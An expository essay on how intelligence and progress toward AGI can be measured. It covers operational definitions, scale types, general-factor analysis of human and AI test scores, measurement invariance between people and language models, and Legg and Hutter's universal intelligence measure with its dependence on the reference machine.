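# Operational Definitions of Intelligence and the Measurement of Closeness to AGI

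## What it takes to measure intelligence

In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he personally believed that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI system with broad ability at about the human level or above. He stated no test for it and, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, left users to decide whether the new model qualified. People disagree about how broad that ability must be and how far above the human level, and they have disagreed for longer about intelligence itself. Psychologists have been testing human intelligence for more than a century, and AI researchers have adopted many of their ideas and some of their disagreements. Anyone who wants to call one system more intelligent than another, or closer to AGI, has to decide what to observe, how to turn it into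 a number, and what they can conclude from that number.

### Operational definitions

An operational definition gives the procedure or observation used to decide whether, or how much, a thing has a property. For example, the psychologist Edward Tolman defined a rat's hunger by the time since it last ate, because he needed something he could control in an experiment. "The desire for food" is closer to what people mean by hunger, but an experimenter can't use that definition to determine which of two rats is hungrier.

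The idea of an operational definition goes back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist whose laboratory reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had managed before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, and Bridgman began to wonder what a claim about pressure meant when no instrument could check it. In a 1927 book he applied the same question to length. We measure a table with a ruler, but astronomers measure the distance to the moon by timing a light signal there and back. Bridgman held that these are two operations and therefore, strictly, two concepts. They may share the name "length" only because their results agree, within experimental error, wherever we can perform both.

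Bridgman also worried about applying an old procedure to a new kind of case. The naive way to measure a moving street car is to climb aboard with a metre stick and proceed as usual. But the result might depend on whether one jumps on from behind or from in front, or on the material of the stick, which never mattered before. Bridgman thought only experiment could tell. A similar problem arises when a researcher gives an intelligence test written for people to a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. The procedure looks the same, but the result may depend on details that nobody had to specify for a schoolchild, such as whether the model has read the questions before or has access to a calculator.

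Psychology had an early example of the strictest kind of operational definition. Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure, a line that Legg and Hutter (2007) include in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. This settles what intelligence is, but it also makes every intelligence test valid by definition, and two tests that disagree define two different intelligences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many psychologists had come by the 1950s to treat operational definitions as provisional tools, which pick out indicators of a property without claiming to capture all of it. On that view, one can still ask whether a definition is a good one.

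The looser view requires distinguishing between a property, a test and a score. KPU's *Understanding Psychological Measurement*, a textbook chapter, describes measurement as assigning scores to individuals so that the scores represent some characteristic of those individuals, and gives the bathroom scale as an example. A person's weight is the property, stepping on the scale is the test, and the number on the display is the score. People rarely confuse these, partly because anyone can check the scale against known weights. Intelligence has no equivalent of known weights, so people tend to treat the score as the property. "The model is at 85%" describes the model's answers to one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, but it sounds like a fact about a mind.

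### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the consistency of scores across repeated measurements of an unchanged property. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms, then 74, then 68 within a minute is unreliable. AI test scores can also vary between runs, because most AI systems generate their answers partly at random. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, warn that one system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task, especially a complex task with many steps. A two-point lead on a single run may therefore be due to chance.

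Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. A "construct" is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, after a committee of the American Psychological Association had tried to specify what test makers should investigate before they publish a test. Suppose a child who moved from Brazil last month and knows little English takes an arithmetic test made up of long English word problems. The child will do badly today and just as badly tomorrow, so the test may be perfectly reliable, but for this child it measures English rather than arithmetic.

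High scores can mislead in the same way. A model whose training data contained the test questions can do well by recall, even if the test was meant to measure something else. Evidence for construct validity is always indirect. If the scores reflect the ability, they should predict other things we would expect from someone or something with that ability, and predictions about very different kinds of behaviour are stronger evidence than predictions about similar behaviour. Burnell and colleagues therefore want several tasks for each ability, in varied formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines.

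### Order, distance and proportion

Even if a test is reliable and valid, it remains unclear what conclusions its scores support. In the 1930s, a committee of British scientists spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured, without reaching agreement. S. S. Stevens, a psychologist at Harvard, thought the members really disagreed about the meaning of "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed calling any assignment of numerals by rule a measurement, then classifying scales by how much the numerals can be changed without losing information. The weakest scales only label things, as the numbers on football shirts do. Three stronger types matter for measuring intelligence.

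| Scale | What the numbers preserve | Harmless changes to a score *x* | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any function that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and equal differences | *ax* + *b*, with *a* above zero | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Order, equal differences and equal ratios | *ax*, with *a* above zero | Length |

A statement about measurements is meaningful only if it stays true when the scale is replaced by an equally valid one. The ratio of 20 to 10 degrees Celsius fails this test because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and the ratio changes with the position of zero. Two metres is still twice one metre when both are converted to inches, because zero length is the same in either unit. Saying that one system is "twice as intelligent" as another therefore requires a ratio scale of intelligence, with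 a true zero.

"60% of the way to AGI" asks for slightly less. It is a claim about a fraction of a distance,

(*s* − *s*₀) / (*s*_AGI − *s*₀),

where *s* is the system's score, *s*₀ the starting point and *s*_AGI the score at which AGI begins. A change of unit or of zero cancels out of this fraction, so an interval scale is enough, provided that everyone accepts the two end points. An ordinal scale is not enough. Let the start be 0, the threshold 100 and the system's score 60. Now square every score. All systems keep their order, so on an ordinal scale nothing has changed, but the system stands at 3,600 out of 10,000, which is 36% of the way.

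Benchmark percentages do not solve the problem. Counts of correct answers form a ratio scale, so 80 correct answers are twice as many as 40, but the system that gave them is not necessarily twice as intelligent. If the benchmark gains a hundred easy questions that both systems get right, the totals become 180 and 140. The better system's score is then less than 1.3 times the other's, though neither system has changed.

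Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales. He pointed out that even an average assumes equal intervals, but he tolerated averages of ordinal scores because they often led to useful results. He also thought that psychologists did not need to define zero intelligence, because the differences between people are small compared with the amount they all have. This reasoning does not extend to machines, since a comparison may range from a pocket calculator to a system that proves new theorems. Saying that one system is twice as intelligent as another requires a defined zero.

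A better measuring operation could still move intelligence beyond an ordinal scale. The Mohs scale of hardness records only which minerals scratch which others, but later methods measure hardness on ratio scales, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* points out. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, reject Stevens's scheme as a guide to data analysis. They object mainly to its use for choosing statistical methods, and a claim that one system is twice as intelligent as another still requires a ratio scale.

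### From "intelligence" to "AGI"

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland made the first known use of the term AGI in 1997, in a paper about future weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples included running a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or work the way a brain does.

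The term caught on through a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers "2002 or so". The editors avoided the existing phrase "strong AI" partly because it implied that everyone else's work was "weak", and partly because philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

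The book's definition differs from Gubrud's. It requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, skill at many kinds of complex problems in many settings, and the capacity to learn to solve problems unknown to the system at its creation. A system that could take over any job in a factory or an army but did not understand itself would meet Gubrud's definition of AGI but not the book's. The reverse is true of a self-aware system that learned readily but could replace people in only half of their jobs.

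Intelligence comes in degrees, and a crow or a toddler has some. AGI is a category of machines that have enough intelligence over a wide enough range. Measuring closeness to AGI therefore requires a threshold and a rule about breadth as well as a measure of intelligence. The rule cannot require equal ability on all problems because, as Goertzel concedes, every real system will be better at some problems than at others. A test that gives only a pass or a fail could identify an AGI, but it could not rank two systems that both fail.

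### Some seventy definitions

In 2007 Legg and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter gathered every definition of intelligence they could find. Their list has 71 entries: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it has to do with the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into their own definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They had already given this definition a mathematical form, known as universal intelligence, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006).

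The agreement is looser than it sounds. Legg and Hutter do not say how many entries have each feature, and some fit poorly. The psychologist Lewis Terman's entry, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", mentions neither goals nor an environment. The deepest split in the list is over whether intelligence is the ability to do things or the ability to learn them. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky defined it as the ability to solve hard problems, while the psychologist Herbert Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity". Minsky's definition would favour a program that starts with ten thousand skills and never gains another over one that starts with none but can master any of them in an afternoon, at least until the second program has had time to learn. Woodrow's would favour the second. Legg and Hutter treat learning as implicit in their own definition because it helps an agent to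 succeed in many environments. It does help, but how much depends on which environments the tester picks and how long the test lasts.

Experts who judge the same kind of machine disagree for similar reasons. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) doubts that more effort would produce a universal definition. He cites researchers who considered GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI language model, an early, incomplete AGI because of its wide range of abilities. Yann LeCun, a founder of modern machine learning, instead rated the AI systems of the day below a house cat because they planned and reasoned badly. Nguyen attributes the disagreement to their using one word for different facets of intelligence. Using separate words for the facets would make such debates more precise, but it would not settle which facet matters most for AGI.

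### The choices behind every measure

Whoever builds a measure has to take a position on these matters, openly or by default:

- Which tasks to include. Gubrud's definition would call for flying aircraft and running mines. Burnell and colleagues would test attention, memory and social understanding, among other abilities.
- How much weight each task gets. A system that scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in memory beats one with 60 and 55 on a plain average, and loses to it if memory counts double.
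- Whom to compare the system with. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A system could outscore most of that group in chemistry and still know less than any working chemist.
- What help to allow. The software around a model during a test, its harness, controls the model's tools, its memory and what it sees at each step. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole package, and accept an awkward consequence: a model then gains intelligence from a better harness, much as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.
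- Whether to score performance or learning. A test of performance records what a system can do on the day. A test of learning has to present something new and record how fast the system improves, which means that the tester must also know what the system had learned beforehand.

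## Intelligence as the common factor in human test scores

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The best-known measure of human intelligence grew out of this pattern, which later researchers found in many populations and with many sets of tests, as Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A person's vocabulary score is therefore some guide to their spatial skill, but many people can still do well on one and poorly on the other.

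### How factor analysis finds *g*

Suppose a few hundred people take four tests: arithmetic, vocabulary, mental rotation (imagining an object turned around) and digit span (repeating a string of digits). The correlations between their scores, shown below, are invented, but the average of 0.45 is realistic.

| | Arithmetic | Vocabulary | Mental rotation | Digit span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
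| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mental rotation | 0.54 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit span | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables that could have produced such a table. With only one, which psychologists call *g* for general intelligence, the model of a person's standardised score on test *i* is

score*ᵢ* = λ*ᵢ* *g* + *eᵢ*.

The loading λ*ᵢ* is the strength of the test's relation to *g*, and *eᵢ* covers everything peculiar to the test, including luck. If these peculiar parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. That is enough to work backwards. For arithmetic,

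λ² = (0.63 × 0.54) / 0.42 = 0.81,

so the loading is 0.9. The same method gives 0.7 for vocabulary, 0.6 for mental rotation and 0.5 for digit span. Using digit span in place of vocabulary or mental rotation again gives 0.9 for arithmetic, which is a sign that one factor is enough for this table. Real tables never fit so exactly, and software looks for the loadings that come closest.

A test's squared loading is the share of its variance (the spread in people's scores) that *g* accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 49%, 36% and 25%, an average of 48%. In real sets of intelligence tests, according to Gignac and Szodorai, *g* typically accounts for 35 to 50% of the variance, so at least half comes from narrower abilities and chance.

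The loadings also provide an aggregation rule, a formula for combining many scores into one. An estimate of a person's *g* gives arithmetic more weight than digit span because arithmetic has more in common with the other tests. This weighting requires no judgment about which test matters more, but it does depend on which tests are included. If the testers replaced mental rotation and digit span with two more tests of word knowledge, the common factor would become largely verbal. Among broad sets of tests, the choice has made little difference in research cited by Krakauer, where *g* factors from independently built sets correlated above 0.95.

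The common factor, *g*, need not have a single cause. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and other psychologists have proposed processing speed or a particular brain network. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that overlap between tests could produce the same correlations. If the mind has 100 independent processes and each test draws equally on a random 50 of them, two tests will share about 25 and their scores will correlate at about 0.5, although no general ability exists. In a more recent theory of this kind, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway propose that different tests draw on overlapping sets of processes, and that most tests use the ones that control attention and working memory. Others suggest that abilities help one another to grow, as when a larger vocabulary helps a child follow a maths lesson. Under all these accounts, *g* is a valid statistical summary, and each explains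 why it predicts performance on new tests. They differ on whether *g* corresponds to a single thing in the mind that a researcher could find or an engineer could build.

### An IQ score is a rank

The first standardised intelligence test, by Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, expressed a child's performance as a mental age. In 1912 William Stern divided mental age by actual age to get the intelligence quotient, or IQ (*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, 2025). A ten-year-old who performs like an average twelve-year-old has an IQ of 1.2, usually written as 120. The ratio makes little sense for adults, because a forty-year-old who performs like an average twenty-year-old would have an IQ of 50.

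Modern IQ tests compare people with others of their own age. The publisher gives the test to a large sample, then sets the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. An IQ of 115 is higher than about 84% of the population's, and an IQ of 130 is higher than about 98%. If everyone became much better at reasoning, the average IQ would still be 100 after the publisher tested a new sample.

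*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) tested six AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on parts of the Wechsler test, the most widely used IQ test for adults. Clinical psychologists scored the answers and converted the scores into percentile ranks among people. These ranks are useful as long as a model scores within the human range. In a sample of 2,000 people, only two or three would have an IQ above 145. If a model outscored everyone in the sample, its IQ could not show by how much.

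### CHC theory and its critics

Most psychologists think that intelligence has many parts, whether or not they also believe in *g*. The most widely used classification of these parts is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which has three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow abilities, such as reading comprehension and spatial relations. Closely correlated narrow abilities form broad abilities, of which Gignac and Szodorai count 17 in a 2018 version of the theory. These include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), visual processing, working memory and several kinds of acquired knowledge. Broad abilities correlate with one another at about 0.60 to 0.65, and the theory places *g* at the top level to account for these correlations. A later proposal for an AGI score takes its list of abilities from CHC theory.

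Even supporters of CHC theory disagree about its top level, *g*. John Carroll, whose survey of earlier factor analyses gave the theory its three levels, consistently considered *g* plausible. John Horn preferred a set of correlated broad abilities with nothing above them. Later CHC theorists have said that readers who share Horn's view can ignore *g*.

In *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* (2019), the psychologists Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom criticized the middle level instead. They argued that independent analyses of the leading CHC-based tests often find fewer broad abilities than the theory predicts, and that once the variance due to *g* is removed, most broad-ability scores contain too little reliable information to support conclusions about an individual. If they are right, a person's cognitive profile, the set of separate scores on different abilities, adds little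 to the overall score. That conclusion would apply to people, whose abilities are substantially correlated. For a machine that could write fluent essays but not read a clock face, the profile would be much more informative than the average.

### Achievement and intelligence

Gignac and Szodorai propose an operational definition of intelligence meant for both people and machines. They define an AI system's intelligence as its maximal capacity to complete a novel standardised task using computational algorithms, scored against answers that anyone can verify. The human version replaces algorithms with perceptual and cognitive processes.

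Requiring problems to be novel separates intelligence from achievement, which is Gignac and Szodorai's term for a skill gained through teaching or practice. They describe two college students who practised repeating digits for about 250 hours and raised their digit spans to 68 and 82, compared with about seven for a typical adult. The students had not become ten times better at remembering in general. In other research, training people on digits did not even improve their memory for letters. A bar exam measures achievement because the candidates have studied for it, whereas an intelligence test should present problems that nobody taking it has practised.

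By this standard, most benchmark scores measure achievement, since developers train their models on similar material and sometimes on the test questions. Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that AI systems had shown achievement, and perhaps expertise, but much less evidence of intelligence. The standard is hard to apply because novelty comes in degrees. A psychologist can usually assume that a new kind of puzzle is new to a schoolchild, but a language model may have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles, and outsiders can rarely check. An unsolved mathematical problem is a clearer case, because the model cannot have learned the answer.

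### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Suppose a reasoning test includes a question about cricket. British test takers will do better on it than equally able Americans, so the test compares the two groups unfairly. Psychologists say that it lacks measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, an argument against giving human tests to AI systems, use this definition:

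*F*(*X* | ξ, group) = *F*(*X* | ξ).

Here ξ is the ability, *X* the scores and *F* their distribution. Among test takers of equal ability, in other words, belonging to one group or the other makes no difference to the scores they can expect. A simple linear model of the answer to item *i* shows how this can fail:

*Xᵢ* = α*ᵢ* + λ*ᵢ* ξ + ε*ᵢ*.

The baseline α*ᵢ* sets how easy the item is, λ*ᵢ* is its loading on the ability, and ε*ᵢ* is noise. The cricket question has a higher baseline for British people, while digit span has a different loading for language models. A model can repeat a hundred digits because the whole string remains in its input, so this ability is almost no evidence of its other abilities.

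Ben Goertzel gave another example of a loading that differs between people and programs, in the comments on *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, a blog post by Goertzel and Wigmore (2011). Among people, skill at verbal analogies ("lawyer is to client as doctor is to...") correlates with many other useful abilities. The programs that solved such analogies reasonably well at the time had no other useful abilities, so a score on analogies helped predict what else a person could do, but not what else a program could do. Today's language models can do much more than analogies, so the example no longer settles whether the loading differs. Even if the loading is positive among models, it could still be far from the human one.

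Researchers have tested invariance between people and models most directly with personality questionnaires, and the models failed. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which three models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites. Their answers also did not group into five traits as human answers do. Indiscriminate agreement is less of a problem in ability tests, which have right answers, but models also differ from people in which questions are hard for them. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compared 18 models with human test takers in three subjects and found none reliable enough to replace people in trials of a new test. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that ten models systematically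 underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions. Models often preserve much of the human ranking of questions by difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests.

Invariance can also fail when all the test-takers are AI models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examined how AI models answered the same questions in different languages. After a correction for overall differences between the languages, 48% of the items in a set of school maths problems and 32% of the items in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, still shifted in difficulty relative to English. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A company could raise its model's average score by training it on law, but few people would say that this made the model more generally intelligent.

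These failures undermine the inference that a model has the other abilities we would expect in a person with the same score. They don't make the raw scores false, and anyone who needs answers to such questions can still use a model that answers 90% of an exam correctly.

### Looking for a common factor among AI models

Researchers can avoid comparing AI models with people by treating the models as a separate population and testing whether they have a *g* factor. Gignac and Szodorai go further and define AGI as the variance that AI systems' scores share across diverse tasks. On this definition AGI has no threshold. Psychologists have found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans, and Gignac and Szodorai expect to find one among AI systems at nearly every level of ability. The definition is consistent with psychology but doesn't fit how most people use the term. A group of weak programs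 would show AGI if their scores on different tasks were correlated, but a single highly capable system could not show it alone because there would be no differences between systems to analyse.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) ran an early large test of the idea in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, common sense and knowledge of various subjects. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Both figures are well above those for humans. The average score was only 49%, so the strong common factor did not indicate high ability.

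Ilić and Gignac had also expected to find four broad abilities from CHC theory, but that model did not fit. They found only one narrower factor, which combined reading with knowledge. They suggest the correlations were high partly because AI tests are long and models don't get tired, which leaves less random error in the scores. But even among the shorter tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a good human battery, and none measured spatial ability, memory span or speed.

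Studies from 2026 also found strong common factors. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of logic and language puzzles. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten popular benchmarks, and Krakauer used five that cover knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers six areas of creativity.

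| Study | AI models | Tests | Variance on the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance the factors explain |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas | 82% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Kearns's figure excludes the variance specific to each task, which makes the figure larger. Krakauer used principal component analysis, a related method that does not separate out luck and other factors specific to one test. With that method, the main dimension in the invented table of four human tests would account for 59% of the variance instead of 48%. Even so, the correlations among AI models are real and large and need an explanation.

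### Size, training and time

Developers can improve a language model at almost everything by giving it more parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns), more data and more computing power. Sühr and colleagues warn that scores on different benchmarks may correlate only because they all track the computing power used in training. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its general factor score. When Kearns statistically removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation between tasks, but the remaining correlation is about as strong as the one found in people.

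Kearns nevertheless argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. In a statistical model that included size and let scores rise along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, two large factors replaced the dominant one, with 41% and 36% of the explained variance. But the curve without size produced almost the same split, 41% and 37%, so the split is poor evidence against a general ability. Kearns also hid one task at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it. On all 19 tasks, predictions based on the other tasks had a lower error than predictions from size alone, which is evidence of something beyond size. The tasks share a benchmark and a multiple-choice format, however, which may account for some of this advantage.

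None of the researchers could remove the overall effect of training compute, because companies often keep the amount of data and computing power secret. Krakauer used release date as a rough substitute. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which alone can make test scores correlate. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the main component still accounted for 77% of the variance, down from 90%.

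Even if compute explained all the correlations, the reason would remain unclear. More compute may make models better at thinking in general, in which case the common factor is a real ability with a known cause. Or the companies with the most compute may also collect the most practice material for popular benchmarks, in which case the factor partly measures preparation. Tests that no company has prepared for would help distinguish these explanations, since only a general ability should carry over to them.

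The common factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four released from September 2024, when models began to appear that reason at length before answering. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges. If the trend is real, a single number describes newer systems less well than older ones.

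Krakauer also turned the factor into a scale from 0 to 100, similar to the common scales used by current statistical capability indices. Llama 2 70B Chat, a Meta model from 2023, scores 0, GPT-4 scores 58, and OpenAI's o1-preview scores 100. The end points are the weakest and strongest models in the sample, so a score of 100 does not mean that a system has reached AGI. Adding a stronger model would lower GPT-4's score even though its abilities had not changed.

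## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a measure of intelligence that, unlike an IQ or factor score, does not depend on a comparison group. They wanted an absolute scale because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and new machines keep appearing. They informally defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, then turned that definition into a formula that applies in principle to a fly, a person or a chess program.

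### Agents, environments and rewards

The agent is whatever the tester is measuring, and the environment is everything it interacts with. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two coins. In each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up when both coins are tossed, and wins the coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the money won is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, since that happens in half of all tosses. If the coins are strongly biased towards heads, a good agent will notice after some rounds and switch to guessing two.

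Rewards let a tester set a goal without explaining it. A trainer can't describe a trick to a dog, but can hand out treats until the dog works out what earns them. Almost any task fits this format. In chess, for example, the reward could be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else.

The agent's success in one environment, *V*, is the total reward it can expect to collect there. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and sticks with it, while another explores for 80 rounds at 0.2 per round and then earns 1.0. After 100 rounds the first has 90 and the second has 36, but after 1,000 rounds the first has 900 and the second has 936. Researchers often deal with this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, but then rewards beyond some horizon hardly count, even in tasks that need a longer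 one. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time.

Apart from that limit, they include every environment that a computer program could simulate. Games of chance qualify, because the program only has to compute the probabilities.

### Why simple environments count most

An agent now has a separate *V* for each of infinitely many environments, so the measure needs a rule for combining them. A plain average will not work, because infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1. Equal weights would be useless even for a finite set of problems. For example, imagine that a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. After 01, the string may be 010 or 011, so either guess is right for one string and wrong for the other. The same is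 true after every other beginning, so every guessing rule is right for exactly four of the eight possible strings and gets the same average score.

This is a small case of the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem shows that no method beats any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their measure does not use. They are right, but the theorem also means that any measure of general ability has to favour some problems over others, and that choice needs a justification.

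They justify giving simple environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 when *k* runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. An examiner marks 58 wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated. With the weighting, an agent that expects simple explanations should do well on average.

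Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K* because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a *K* of about a trillion, since no program much shorter than the record itself will reproduce it. The *K* of an environment is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that describes it. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

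Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ. In words, multiply the agent's expected reward in each environment by that environment's weight, then add up the results. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, because a bit has two possible values. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of about a thousandth, and one of 20 bits about a millionth. All the weights together come to no more than 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1.

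The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An elaborate simulated world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. A short program can define a very hard task, such as factoring large numbers.

### From random actions to AIXI

The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores lowest, apart from agents that try to fail. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low despite its high reward at chess, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue cannot do anything else. An agent that only remembers which action brought the highest reward after each observation would score higher than Deep Blue, because it gains some reward in a vast number of simple environments.

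Memory and foresight raise the score further. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent gets a small reward for each round it rests at the bottom. Climbing brings no reward, but sliding down in the next round brings a much larger reward than resting. An agent that considers only the next reward stays on the ground, while one that looks two rounds ahead climbs.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score on this scale because it maximises exactly what the formula measures. It considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Nobody can build AIXI, since its calculations include *K*, which no program can compute.

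Legg and Hutter did not know where people would rank. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, so they wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms. Because the human level on the formula's scale of intelligence is unknown, nobody can use the formula to measure how far a system is from AGI.

### The choice of reference machine

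The length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, more formally, on the reference machine that runs it. Legg and Veness point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that a machine like Lisp, a programming language good at handling lists, would favour environments built from lists, while one like Prolog, a language for logical rules, would favour logical environments.

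Suppose there are only two environments, one about lists and one about logic. Agent X earns 0.9 with lists and 0.1 with logic, while agent Y earns 0.1 with lists and 0.9 with logic. On the Lisp-like machine, the program for the list environment is 2 bits long and the program for the logic environment is 6. On the Prolog-like machine, these lengths are reversed.

| Reference machine | Weight of lists | Weight of logic | X's score | Y's score |
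|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp-like | 2⁻² = 0.25 | 2⁻⁶ ≈ 0.016 | 0.227 | 0.039 |
| Prolog-like | 2⁻⁶ ≈ 0.016 | 2⁻² = 0.25 | 0.039 | 0.227 |

X is almost six times as intelligent as Y on the first machine, and Y is almost six times as intelligent as X on the second, though neither agent has changed.

The choice of machine matters much more in the intelligence formula than in many other uses of *K*. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other by running a translator program, so changing the machine changes *K* by at most the length of the translator. A four-bit change is negligible for a string with a complexity of a million bits. But *K* is an exponent in the intelligence formula, so a four-bit change multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 16, and a 100-bit change does so by a factor of about 10³⁰.

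Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes if the reference machine is chosen to favor it. Such a machine gives most of the weight to an environment that works normally as long as an agent behaves exactly like the chosen agent, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation.

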